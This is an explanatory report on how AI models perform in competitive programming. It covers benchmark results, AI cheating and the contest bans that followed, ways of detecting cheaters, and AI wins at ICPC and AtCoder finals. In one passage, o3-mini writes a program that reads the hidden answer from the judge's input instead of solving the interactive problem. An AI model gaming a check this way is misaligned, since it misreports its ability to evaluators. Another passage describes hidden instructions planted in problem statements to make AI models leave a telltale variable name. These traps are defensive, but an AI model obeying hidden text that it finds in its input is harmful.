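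Pass rates can mislead when some types of problem are harder than others, so the researchers estimated a separate rating for each type. For example, o4-mini solved 75% of the problems that need "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, but only 37% of those that need a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about parts of a list. The segment-tree problems had an average difficulty rating of 2629, compared with 1777 for the two-pointers problems. After adjusting for this, o4-mini's rating was 2495 on segment trees and 1923 on two pointers.

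Models did best on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems. o4-mini performed above grandmaster level on segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the answers to smaller subproblems. Most models had ratings below 1500 on game theory and several other observation-heavy types. They also struggled with problems that require handling many separate cases.

The researchers suggest that models do well on knowledge-heavy problems because the standard code for them appears in the training data. Another possible reason is that human ratings exaggerate how hard these problems are for a model. Segment-tree solutions are often long, and a person needs much of the contest to write one correctly, while a model can write it in seconds.

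### Reading the failed programs

The medalists also reviewed, line by line, 125 failed programs by o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors than the people did in the logic of its algorithms, and 25 fewer in implementing that logic. In the editorial experiment by Hadhoud and colleagues, models often failed to write a working program even when given the official explanation. The two findings are compatible, because o3-mini could make fewer coding mistakes than people with the same rating and still make many.

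o3-mini also failed the sample cases in the problem statement 45 more times than the people did. They could run their programs before submitting them, and o3-mini could not, so this difference partly reflects the test conditions.

The strangest failures came on interactive problems, where a solution has to discover hidden information by exchanging messages with the judge's program. On one, o3-mini, on its high setting, wrote a program that checked whether the input already contained the hidden answer, as the input does when contestants test one another's solutions. If it did, the program printed that answer, and otherwise it printed a guess.

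With ten tries per problem instead of one, o4-mini's rating at its medium setting rose from 1793 to 2334, though it still solved no hard problems. Game theory, greedy algorithms and case work were among the areas that improved most, probably because a model can guess a rule and submit it without proving it. Some of the weakness on observation-heavy problems therefore came from allowing only one attempt.

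OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and tools for running code. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to these tools, but the two ratings probably also come from different contests and scoring methods. They conclude that models owed their high scores mainly to precise coding and tools, "not superior reasoning", and remained well below elite humans.

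### Later scores by difficulty

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each tier on two newer sets of LiveCodeBench Pro problems, one from January to April 2025 and one from April to July. The percentages imply that the first set has 89 easy, 60 medium and 17 hard problems, and the second has 97, 57 and 13. The last column of this table gives an overall score calculated using those counts.

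| Model | Problems from 2025 | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | January–April | 96.6% | 75.0% | 5.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | April–July | 91.8% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January–April | 94.4% | 70.0% | 5.9% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | April–July | 94.8% | 45.6% | 7.7% | 71% |
| o4-mini, high setting | January–April | 85.4% | 51.7% | 0% | 64% |
| o4-mini, high setting | April–July | 84.5% | 29.8% | 0% | 59% |
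| gpt-oss-120b, high setting | January–April | 88.8% | 41.9% | 0.7% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high setting | April–July | 88.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 62% |

GPT-5.2 solved four of the 30 hard problems, while o4-mini solved none. It also led o4-mini by 23 percentage points on the medium problems in the first set and by 30 on those in the second. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in late 2025, when all these problems had been public for months, so familiarity with them may have contributed to the two models' lead.

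All four models scored lower on the medium problems in the second set. Memorization can't explain o4-mini's drop, because its training data ended in May 2024, before either set existed. Two sets with the same tier labels can therefore differ considerably in difficulty.

In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues reported overall scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, averaged over eight runs with one attempt per problem. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 scored 83.8%, the two DeepSeek V4 models 78.2% and 69.5%, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra 72.6%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 66.4%.

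These figures are not comparable with the 0% and 53% from 2025, which are scores for single tiers. In the table above, gpt-oss-120b scores more than 60% overall while solving almost no hard problems. A model that solved every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would score about 90% on the first set and 92% on the second. If Ficek and colleagues used a similar mix of problems, even GLM 5.2 could have reached 83.8% without solving any hard problems.

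Studies can also disagree on a model's overall score. The tier results that Yang and colleagues report for Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-2 imply an overall score of about 60%, but Ficek and colleagues measured 45.6%. The problems or test settings may have differed.

### Was the 2025 conclusion right?

LiveCodeBench Pro correctly found that the models it tested in 2025 were well below elite humans. Its results were a poor guide to how long that would last, because a score of zero doesn't show how close a solver is to success. According to the rating formula, a solver's chance on a problem rated 3300 is about 2% at a rating of 2600, 15% at 3000 and 64% at 3400. Steady improvement therefore barely changes scores on the hard tier at first, but raises them a lot later. By 2026 companies were reporting ratings above 3400, though from other tests.

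Tools and precise coding now seem a weaker explanation for the high scores. When Yang and colleagues let their own model run Python code, its score on medium problems rose by six percentage points in one set and nine in the other. Those gains are much smaller than GPT-5.2's lead over o4-mini, so better tools alone probably can't explain that lead.

It is less clear whether models have become good at observation-heavy problems. The later scores are divided by difficulty, not by type, so a model could have solved most of the newer medium problems while remaining weak at this type. In 2025 the researchers found that reasoning at length raised DeepSeek's rating by almost 1,400 points in combinatorics but by very little in game theory. They left open whether this was a lasting limit of the method or one that stronger reasoning would overcome.

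### Ranking models against olympiad contestants

Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly in *LiveOIBench*. They collected 403 problems from 72 contests held between 2023 and 2025 in 14 olympiads for school pupils. Most of these olympiads publish their full tests and results, so the researchers could give each model partial credit for subtasks and rank its total against the real contestants' scores.

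GPT-5 did best of 34 models. On average it beat 81.76% of the human contestants, and it earned enough points for a gold medal in half of the contests. It fully solved 63% of the problems. Zou and colleagues conclude that it still fell short of the top contestants, who usually beat more than 90% of the field.

The average doesn't show how much results varied between contests. At its high setting, gpt-oss-120b also reached gold in half of the contests, but it beat only 72.88% of contestants on average, so it must have done much worse than GPT-5 in some of the others. The models also wrote eight programs per problem, and only the best one counted. Olympiad contestants can usually submit several programs too, but they must write them within a few hours.

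This comparison makes the gap between models and people easier to interpret than a pass rate does. Most of the human contestants did worse than GPT-5, even though it failed more than a third of the problems.

### How a wrong program passes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AetherCode* that earlier benchmarks made models look better than they were, partly because their tests let wrong programs through. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of any non-empty block of consecutive numbers in a list. A common mistake is to start with a best sum of 0 and replace it whenever a larger one appears. For 4, −6, 5 the program correctly prints 5. For −3, −1, −2 it prints 0, although the right answer is −1.

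The mistake matters only if every number is negative. If a test has ten numbers chosen at random from −10 to 10, this happens about once in 1,700 tests, so a hundred such tests would have only about a 6% chance of catching the mistake. An experienced setter would include an all-negative list on purpose. Tests with short lists also miss programs that are far too slow for the real limits, because those programs still finish in time.

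Wang and colleagues collected more than 30,000 correct and incorrect programs that people had written for 456 contest problems. An AI system wrote tests that rejected 89.9% of the wrong programs. The researchers then hired 67 competitive programmers to write tests aimed at the rest, until the tests rejected every wrong program in the collection and accepted every correct one. New programs could still contain mistakes that nobody had anticipated, so reviewers with at least three ICPC gold medals each also looked for missing cases.

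If a model writes a correct program with probability p, and the tests accept a share m of its wrong programs, its measured score is

p + (1 − p)m

This is the same formula as for a solver who remembers some solutions, and the apparent gap between strong and weak models shrinks here too. With m at 10.1%, a model that really solves 35.5% of problems appears to solve 42%, and one that solves 4.4% appears to solve 14%. Repeated attempts increase the error. If a model writes eight wrong programs with unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is about 57%. A model often repeats the same mistake, so the real figure would be lower.

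Zou and colleagues cite an even higher error rate of nearly 50% for the tests that Li and colleagues made for AlphaCode. That figure also counts programs that gave correct answers too slowly, which Li and colleagues' own figure of 4% leaves out.

On *AetherCode*, o4-mini at its high setting scored 35.5% overall. It scored 65.3% on easy problems, 32.1% on medium, 8.0% on hard and 3.8% on "extreme" problems, which no human had solved during the contest. These low scores don't show how much weak tests had inflated models' scores elsewhere, because the problems were also harder. Running the same programs against both weak and strong tests would be a better comparison. Weak tests can't explain the later progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, which used the contests' own tests from the beginning.

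Each of these benchmarks defines "hard" differently. *AetherCode* calls roughly the most difficult third of its problems hard. In the study by Jha and Jha, hard problems start at a rating of 1901, so many of them would be medium in LiveCodeBench Pro. On LeetCode's hard problems, *PerfArena* found that 11 of 13 models passed at least 90% of the tasks.

### How quickly fresh tests fill up

A test's easier problems can stop separating models long before models solve the whole test. By February 2026, top models were doing so well in Codeforces' second division that the ratings calculated from those contests might be statistical outliers, according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a Chinese open model.

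New contests provide harder and less familiar problems, but strong models soon do well on them too. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that a ByteDance model, given eight attempts per problem under the official limits, reached gold-medal level in all five ICPC contests it reports on from September to November 2025. The model solved 73.02% of the problems, which is consistent with 46 out of 63.

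Another approach is to make old problems harder. *BenchEvolver* (2026) found that 57 of 80 hard problems in a recent version of LiveCodeBench no longer challenged the strongest models. The researchers used Gemini models to write harder variants of such problems and combined them into a new test of 91 problems. The eight models tested scored from 27.5% (the larger DeepSeek V4 model) to 62.6% (GPT-5.5), so the test again separated strong models. Some of that gap may come from the ten-minute limit on each answer, which penalizes models that reason slowly.

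## Codeforces and AtCoder: problems screened against AI, then bans

Organizers use new contest problems to rank contestants, and researchers use the same problems to test models. The rankings don't measure contestants' skill if contestants get their answers from a model. Some organizers responded by choosing problems that AI could not solve, which stopped working as models improved. Codeforces and AtCoder also banned AI during contests, but they can't see what contestants do at home. An online rating is therefore weaker evidence of a person's skill than it used to be, and weaker than a result from a supervised contest.

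### The Codeforces rule of September 2024

On September 14, 2024, days after OpenAI announced o1, Mike Mirzayanov limited the use of AI in rated Codeforces rounds. He wrote that neural networks had until recently struggled with even the simplest contest problems, and that he expected them to keep improving.

Contestants may still have AI translate a problem statement or complete routine code as they type. They may not give a model any part of a problem and ask for code or an explanation of the solution, or have it fix a program the judge has rejected. Outside contests they can use AI freely.

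If two contestants submitted the same program, and it was not online before the round, Codeforces would still treat this as cheating. A commenter objected that a model can write a different program each time someone asks. Mirzayanov accepted that Codeforces can't strictly enforce every rule online, and pointed out that it had never been able to tell whether a contestant was working alone or with a large team.

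### Choosing problems that o1 failed

Setters could also try to make AI useless to cheaters. The user chromate00 tried this as the main setter of Codeforces Round 1000, a second-division round in January 2025. The strongest model available to the testers was o1, which OpenAI had rated at 1673.

The first draft had six problems, and o1 solved only the third. During testing the team replaced or changed every problem except the second, often for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, one was too hard for its position and another resembled an old Google Code Jam problem. The third problem was the hardest to replace. The setter finally thought of a new one while complaining about the search, and o1 failed to solve it. A harder version of the old third problem became the fourth, and o1 failed to solve that too.

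In the final version, o1 solved only problem A. The setter estimated that it would score 498 points, roughly what a contestant gets for solving a single 500-point problem immediately. That score corresponded to a rating of 911.

Within hours of the report, a commenter wrote that o1 had solved A, D and E on the first try, and soon added that it had also solved C. The commenter estimated that solving the first five problems meant performing above a 2200 rating. Someone rated about 1500 could perhaps solve B themselves and get the other four from o1.

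The table compares the last full test before the round with the commenter's results. The third column gives the highest success rate at which that many attempts in a row would all fail at least 5% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent.

| Problem | Failed attempts before the round | Highest plausible success rate | Commenter's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 11 | 24% | Not solved in two tries |
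| C | 4 | 53% | Solved after three failures |
| D | 2 | 78% | Solved on the first try |
| E | 1 | 95% | Solved on the first try |
| F, easy version | 2 | 78% | Not tried |
| F, hard version | 1 | 95% | Not reported |

One failure on E is very weak evidence that a model can't solve it, since a model that solves a problem half the time also fails half the time. The setter replied that the team had checked several times, but did not give the number of attempts.

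Screening also makes this error more likely. Suppose a model solves each of 20 candidate problems half the time, and a setter tests it twice on each one. On average, the model will fail both attempts on five problems. If the setter keeps those five, the round will look resistant to AI, but the model will still solve each problem half the time.

The two sides may also have tested different things under the name o1. The setter's testers had never seen it think for more than two minutes, but in the commenter's video it thought about problem E for almost seven and a half minutes. Another user copied most of the commenter's prompt and got a wrong answer in under ten seconds. That user later concluded that OpenAI had been giving their account a weaker model.

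DeepSeek-R1's results also varied. One person could not get it to solve anything beyond problem A, even after telling it the key property in B. Another got it to solve B, C and D by giving it a counterexample and the judge's verdicts.

A tester of other rounds explained in the same discussion that no setter can rule out a solution by AI, because many cheaters try different models and prompts during a contest and a small team can't reproduce that. The setter conceded that the round was not fully resistant to AI, but thought it useful to know that problems could partly fool a model.

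The report advises setters to use problems that need several small observations instead of one or two big ones, because strong models usually get the first one or two right. On C, o1 made the first observation but checked too few pairs of candidates. This fits the weakness on observation-heavy problems that *LiveCodeBench Pro* found later that year. But C was one of the problems o1 solved for the commenter, so the advice made problems harder for the model but not unsolvable.

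Setters needed more effort to screen easy problems than hard ones. For *FAIR*, a study of how AI is changing competitive programming, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven problem setters. Three would replace an easy problem that a model solved at once, while two thought that keeping AI out was the platform's job.

Um_nik, who coordinated a Codeforces round in 2025, wrote that the site has no rule requiring problems to resist AI. He had never rejected a problem on those grounds, and said he wouldn't know which ones were resistant.

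### AtCoder Grand Contest 073

AtCoder relied on screening for longer. It runs three series of algorithm contests: the Beginner Contest (ABC), the Regular Contest (ARC) and the Grand Contest (AGC), which has the hardest problems. In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* (2024), AtCoder explained that it assigns problems to each series more by how typical they are than by difficulty. ABC problems are highly typical, and in June 2024 AI could solve about half of them. AI rarely solved past ARC and AGC problems, which require more flexible thinking.

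AtCoder therefore restricted AI only in ABC. It also promised not to choose problems for ARC or AGC that AI could solve on its own. This policy depended on AI doing well mainly on familiar kinds of problems, and would fail once models could solve hard, less familiar ones. In November 2024 AtCoder extended the restrictions to ARC, but still exempted AGC.

On September 28, 2025, AI solved a 1,400-point problem, the third of four in AtCoder Grand Contest (AGC) 073. The contest's administrator had tested the problems with GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 for paying users, until he reached the query limit. In his apology in *AtCoder Grand Contest 073 Announcement*, maroonrk (2025) said he had tested the final wording of the problem only twice, after testing a slightly different version more often. He did not think this was the main cause.

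Two tests were still very few. A model that could solve the problem 20% of the time would have a 64% chance of failing both. If 20 contestants each asked it once, the chance that at least one got a solution would be about 99%.

As far as maroonrk knew, only paid AI plans could solve the problem, so contestants who could afford one had an advantage. He had known that AI was solving some hard problems from other contests, and people had asked him when he would ban it. But he had been "overconfident" that he could find good problems it couldn't solve, and wrote that he could not identify them.

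Because the rules had allowed AI, maroonrk kept the contest rated. Making it unrated would have felt like applying a new law retroactively. He banned AI from future AGCs and promised to hold more of them to reduce this one's effect on the season. He also considered a format between AGC and the top division of ARC. His announcement of AGC 074 confirmed the ban and listed five problems worth between 700 and 1,200 points. Problems in AGC 073 had been worth up to 1,700, so the new contest was probably closer to the format he had in mind.

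### Rules from June 2024 to August 2026

AtCoder's first rule banned only pasting a problem statement into a model. Contestants could still describe the problem to the model in their own words and use its answer, because AtCoder wanted people to be able to tell easily whether they were breaking the rule. It tightened the rules five times in the next 26 months, as this table shows.

| Date | AtCoder contests affected | Main change |
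|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ABC | Ban on giving AI the text or image of a problem |
| November 2024 | ABC and ARC | Ban on using AI to solve problems or get ideas |
| June 2025 | Heuristic contests | Ban on scripts that generate many AI answers |
| July 2025 | Top division of ARC | End of its exemption from the ARC rules |
| October 2025 | ABC, ARC and AGC | Ban on all AI except for translating the problem |
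| August 2026 | Short heuristic contests | Ban on AI except for translation and approved code completion |

After splitting ARC into two divisions, AtCoder exempted the top one from its generative AI rules. *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1* later ended the exemption because models could solve a large share of that division's easier problems.

In November 2024, AtCoder let contestants use AI completion to type faster, but not to get ideas. It withdrew this permission in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) because a completion tool may suggest a sophisticated solution that the contestant did not ask for. AtCoder also told contestants to avoid the AI summaries above search results. Codeforces, by contrast, allowed completion for syntax and minor suggestions in its 2024 rule.

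Heuristic contests set optimization problems for which a perfect answer is out of reach, and score each answer by how good it is. AtCoder was at first more welcoming to AI in these contests. Its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) described AI as a tool that supports human creativity, and banned only the automatic generation of many candidate programs. A year later that distinction no longer worked, because some ordinary chat services would write a program, test it and improve it repeatedly in response to a standard prompt, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026).

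AtCoder then banned conversational AI from short heuristic contests, starting on August 29, 2026. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) cites cost as one reason, because expensive plans offer better models, longer reasoning and more attempts. AtCoder still permits three named code-completion products, because heuristic contests require more code and these tools respond immediately without reasoning at length about the problem.

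AtCoder plans to split its long heuristic contests into a human-only division and a division that allows AI. In a survey of participants, *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), it proposed giving both divisions the same problem but separate ratings. Even the AI division would exclude systems built specifically for these contests, because AtCoder wants to test people, not their ability to develop AI. It may eventually provide everyone with an official model and a fixed allowance, because it does not think tightening the rules after every advance in AI is a good long-term approach.

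In August 2026, AtCoder also began licensing users' programs, including old submissions, to AI companies as training data unless the users opted out. AtCoder (2026) says it needs the income to keep its contests free. The data will probably make its past problems more familiar to future models.

### How common is AI use?

The best available figures come from Pan and colleagues, who collected data on 336 rated Codeforces contests held between 2022 and 2025, with 4.8 million entries and 64 million submissions. Codeforces removed 0.18% of participants for cheating in the top division, about 1.8% in the second, and 2% to 3% in the third and fourth. The share removed did not jump after September 2024, and it fell slightly in the second and third divisions.

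These figures cover all the cheating that Codeforces detected, including copying from friends, but they don't measure how much AI use went unnoticed. A stable removal rate could mean that AI changed little, or that people switched from detectable copying to AI use that Codeforces often misses.

Pan and colleagues therefore looked for changes in how contestants behave. After the 2024 rule, the share of accepted programs written in Python rose markedly, and the number of contestants who solved problems at very regular intervals grew sharply in several types of round. They measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between solutions divided by their average, and treated a value below 0.2 as almost clock-like.

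This is weak evidence of AI use. The measure includes anyone with at least three accepted solutions, so it may depend on only two gaps. A person who solves problems at minutes 10, 30 and 55 has gaps of 20 and 25 minutes, which is regular enough to count. More contestants would also produce more such cases. The use of Python is weak evidence too, because models can write C++ just as easily. Pan and colleagues say the patterns don't prove that any individual cheated, but consider them consistent with automated help becoming more common.

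They also surveyed 207 contestants, of whom 89% agreed that using AI in an official contest is essentially cheating. Only about 61% trusted organizers to enforce the rules fairly and effectively. Few admitted to using AI during contests, but cheaters had reason to hide it or avoid the survey. An official of Luogu, the Chinese site, said his team could catch 200 AI cheaters in one evening, but they would return with new accounts the next week.

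In Codeforces Global Round 29, held in 2025, a problem worth 4,500 points got more correct solutions than one worth 3,000. Um_nik, the round's coordinator, blames cheaters who used AI. A similar reversal happened in a third-division round in November 2024, with a problem that testers had found much harder than the one before it. In a discussion started by TLE_Automaton, someone involved in that round said that most of the correct solutions by rated participants probably came from o1.

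Such reversals also affect honest contestants. Many choose their next problem by how many people have solved it, and in Global Round 29 some skipped easier problems because the hard one looked easy. If Codeforces doesn't remove the cheaters' solutions, the hard problem's difficulty rating will also be too low, which can mislead researchers who rely on the rating.

### Finding contestants who use AI

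A plagiarism detector compares a program with other programs. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) explains that this rarely works on AI-written code because there is usually no earlier source to match. Detectors can still catch people who submit nearly identical answers from the same model, but a contestant can avoid detection by renaming variables or asking the model for a different version.

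Organizers have also hidden traps in problem statements. During an AtCoder Beginner Contest in April 2026, xhsy20231024 copied a statement and found a hidden sentence telling AI models to name a variable "votqi" and not to mention this to the user (*Atcoder's way to prevent generative AI*, 2026). An honest contestant is unlikely to choose that name by chance, so the trap should produce few false accusations. But it catches only people who paste the text and don't read the code that comes back, and the post advises readers to delete the sentence.

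Codeforces users reported a similar trap in a 2026 educational round. wrusb said the name was "multTestQ", having noticed it in a contestant's program, where it held the number of test cases. This is weaker evidence, because a person might choose that name for such a variable.

Volunteers told Pan and colleagues that they had also leaked programs with a deliberate weakness into Telegram groups that share solutions during contests. When an unusual test exposed the weakness, hundreds of submissions failed together, including versions that AI had rewritten to look different.

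Difficult cases require human judgment. In March 2026 Vladosiya, a Codeforces coordinator, defended a ban on a contestant who had risen to a rating of about 2500 in three rounds. The contestant had solved one problem in four and a half minutes, a speed that only a few of the strongest people had matched. Variable names and spacing also changed between submissions for no clear reason. Codeforces also found earlier violations, such as sharing code with a sibling. Vladosiya wrote that absolute proof is impossible because Codeforces has access only to submissions, but that cheaters would overwhelm the site if it waited for proof.

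Some honest people may lose their accounts under this standard. Um_nik thought the removals after Global Round 29 used some "very questionable methods" and might have included several false positives. Volunteers who keep a separate list of cheaters once wrongly flagged a group of people because their programs shared a phrase that AI often writes.

Luogu's official reported very few mistaken bans, with a handful of reversals among thousands of cases. But reversals can undercount mistakes, because some contestants don't appeal. One contestant in the study, who said he had borrowed ideas from classmates, received an AI label and opened a new account instead of appealing.

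Chess websites also have to detect computer help, but they have more evidence. As a commenter on Um_nik's post pointed out, they can compare dozens of moves in each game with a computer's choices, while a contest yields only a few programs. The commenter described a contestant who asks a model for the idea behind one problem per round, always one they had an even chance of solving alone, and then writes the code themselves. This is hard to detect because the code is in the contestant's own style and solving the problem is not surprising.

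Ten such successes in a row would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. With tens of thousands of people competing, some honest contestants will have the same streak. The cheater's rating would also rise after each round, which would make the next success look more normal.

### The effect on ratings

In June 2024 AtCoder thought that AI had made ABC ratings slightly less reliable. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (November 2024) still describes the overall effect on ratings as not significant, though many users were unhappy and enjoyed the contests less. AtCoder published no data with this assessment, but it was plausible at the time because even o1's official rating was well below those of the best contestants. Models that AI companies rate above 3400 could affect ratings across nearly the whole scale.

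Cheating inflates the cheater's rating and can also lower the ratings of honest contestants. Suppose a Codeforces contestant would have finished 100th, as expected, but 20 low-rated accounts use AI and finish higher. The contestant drops to 120th, and the system moves their rating halfway to that of someone expected to finish about 110th.

The damage shrinks once cheaters have high ratings, because the rating formula then predicts that they will win. New accounts do more harm, and banned cheaters can easily create them. Codeforces can recalculate ratings after removing cheaters, but holobino (2025) complained in *Please stop counting mid-contest cheaters in rating changes* that the site still counted people it had banned during a round.

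Pan and colleagues did not measure how far human ratings have shifted, which would be difficult because ratings are relative. If many contestants used AI to the same extent, their order and ratings might barely change, even though the contest would no longer measure unaided skill.

### What an online rating says about a person

A small amount of cheating can have a large effect near the top, where there are few honest contestants. Suppose 20,000 people enter a round and 100 of them can perform at the 2600 level without help. If another 100 people, 0.5% of the entrants, use AI to reach that level, half of the performances there are false. An employer who sees only the rating can't tell the two groups apart.

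The low removal rate in the top division suggests that the situation may be better than this, but that rate includes only detected cases. In March 2026, 123gjweq2 (2026), in *I guess cheaters are now affecting the top 10 of div 1s*, pointed to an account that had risen from about 1,000th place in third-division rounds to ninth in a top-division round within months. 123gjweq2 suspected AI but acknowledged that a strong contestant might have been using a second account.

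Supervised contests avoid most of this uncertainty. At the ICPC and the IOI, officials search contestants before they enter and give them computers on a local network without internet access. Pan and colleagues judge that this almost eliminates outside help. They also recommend comparing online and onsite results, and reviewing anyone who gains 500 rating points online but keeps doing poorly in person. A gap alone would not prove cheating, since people can be nervous at a large event, and an ICPC result belongs to a team of three.

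The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) now chooses its finalists mainly by their results in a proctored championship, according to its *2025-2026 Finalists Announced* (2026). In the 2025–26 season, it held three online contests and invited the best contestants to the championship. Because the online contests still decided who was invited, cheating in them could keep an honest contestant out of the championship.

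Most Codeforces users never reach an event of this kind. One contestant in the *FAIR* study proposed a cheaper check for them: after each round, organizers would pick some accepted programs at random and ask the contestants to explain them. A coach had caught students this way when they could not explain their own code. The check would not catch a contestant who got the idea from a model and then understood it.

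The date of a rating also matters. Someone who reached 2400 by 2023 could have had help from other people, but hardly from GPT-4, which had a rating of 392. If a new account reached 2400 in 2026, you can't tell from the rating alone whether a model did most of the work.

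## AI against the finalists: ICPC 2025 and AtCoder 2025 and 2026

At a supervised final, the human contestants almost certainly have no help from AI. Setters write the problems for the event, so a model that competes at the same time can't have memorized the solutions. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved more problems than any team at the ICPC world finals for university students. Earlier that year another OpenAI model narrowly lost to a human in an AtCoder final, but in July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder finals by wide margins.

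OpenAI also entered the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, where its system ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). It competed in an online track with the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the humans. A year earlier, o1-ioi, which OpenAI had trained further on programming problems, had finished near the middle of the field. In 2025, OpenAI combined several general models and trained none of them for the olympiad.

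The olympiad's arrangements for AI entrants were still fairly loose. In IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026), the president proposes running any AI competition in 2026 in a "more proper and formal way" than in 2025.

### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

On September 4, 2025, teams from 139 universities met in Baku for the ICPC World Finals. They had five hours to solve 12 problems. St. Petersburg State University won with 11, followed by the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University with 10 each and Tsinghua University with 9, according to AI News.

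OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at ICPC 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), it received the same PDF of the problems as the teams, had the same five hours, and sent its programs to an official judge. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes two OpenAI researchers on how the system worked. GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

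GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, each on the first submission. The experimental model solved the hardest one on the ninth submission. The eight rejected attempts would have added 160 minutes to OpenAI's total time, but OpenAI would still have placed first because no team solved all 12 problems.

The 11 correct first submissions show how much better models had become at judging their own programs. In OpenAI's Codeforces test, o3 had solved only 72% of the problems with up to ten submissions for each.

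Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which worked remotely and started ten minutes after the teams. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. With a total time of 677 minutes, it would have placed second among the university teams. It solved problem C, which defeated every team, within half an hour, but failed on two problems that at least one team solved. As with o3 on Codeforces, the problem that people found hardest was not the hardest for the model.

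The task in Problem C is to send liquid through a network of ducts so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority. For any fixed priorities, dynamic programming finds the setting with the best weighted flow. By the minimax theorem, a standard result from game theory, the answer to the original problem is the smallest of these best flows across all possible priorities.

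An example shows why this works. Suppose a pipe can deliver 3 liters a minute to reservoir A, 1 liter a minute to reservoir B, or any mixture. If a share x of the flow goes to A, the reservoirs receive 3x and 1 − x liters a minute. The reservoir that fills more slowly gets the most water when x is 1/4, and both then receive 0.75 liters a minute.

If A has priority w and B has priority 1 − w, the best weighted flow always sends everything to one reservoir, so it is the larger of 3w and 1 − w. This is smallest at w = 1/4, where it is again 0.75, so the program gets the right answer without examining any mixtures. Gemini searched for the best priorities with ternary search, which compares two points in a range and discards the third of the range that can't contain the minimum.

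All of these methods are in textbooks. The hard part was probably to see that they fit a problem about ducts.

Lin and Cheng add that a similar version of the model reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 finals in Google's own tests. Those results are weaker evidence because the problems and their solutions had been public for some time.

The next ICPC World Finals have not taken place, so there are no AI results from them yet. ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026), a draft from July, set the contest for November 19, 2026, in Dubai. The ICPC now lists the event for April 4 to 9, 2027.

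### A narrow human win at AtCoder in 2025

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring about a dozen of the world's best contestants to Japan for each of two divisions. The algorithm division sets several problems with exact solutions, and the heuristic division sets one optimization problem.

In the 2025 heuristic final, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, scored about 1.81 trillion points, and OpenAI's model scored about 1.65 trillion. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) puts the difference at about 9.5%. The model worked for ten hours without human help, led for most of that time, and finished ahead of the other ten human finalists. Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, was exhausted by the end because he had hardly slept during three days of competitions.

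heise online describes the model as comparable to o3. OpenAI did not enter the algorithm division that year because its models were not good enough, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

### OpenAI's two wins in 2026

The 2026 heuristic final lasted two days, with no submissions overnight. Contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) explains that the standings shown during the contest are provisional and the final ranking comes from running each contestant's last program on new inputs. Doing well only on the provisional inputs therefore does not improve a contestant's final rank.

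The organizers chose a problem designed to help human contestants, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

The algorithm final took place the next day. Twelve human finalists and OpenAI's system had seven hours for five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) gives the point values in this table. The last column follows from the best human, tour1st, scoring 4,300 points and no human solving C or E.

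| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | tour1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved within about an hour | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved within about an hour | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved within about an hour | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved later in the contest | Not solved |

The system quickly solved C, but it took far longer over D, which tour1st also solved.

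Two hours into the contest, the system had failed several times at D and E, and no human had solved more than one problem. If the system had stopped there, it would have finished with 3,300 points, 1,000 fewer than tour1st. It needed D or E to win and eventually solved both, for a perfect score of 8,300.

Dębiak, who followed the contest on social media, called D and E unusually hard even for AtCoder. According to The Decoder, he commented that AI used to either find a solution quickly or get nowhere, and that this is no longer the case. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. The system had usually solved everything in earlier AtCoder contests in under an hour. Those contests were already public, so familiarity may have helped, but the system was about as fast on A, B and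 C, which were new.

The result is more striking because AtCoder's onsite algorithm finals, according to Dębiak, require a lot of thought but relatively little code. *LiveCodeBench Pro* found in 2025 that models were weak at problems that depend on noticing a key fact, and left open whether stronger reasoning would help. The AtCoder final suggests that it did, although five problems are a small sample.

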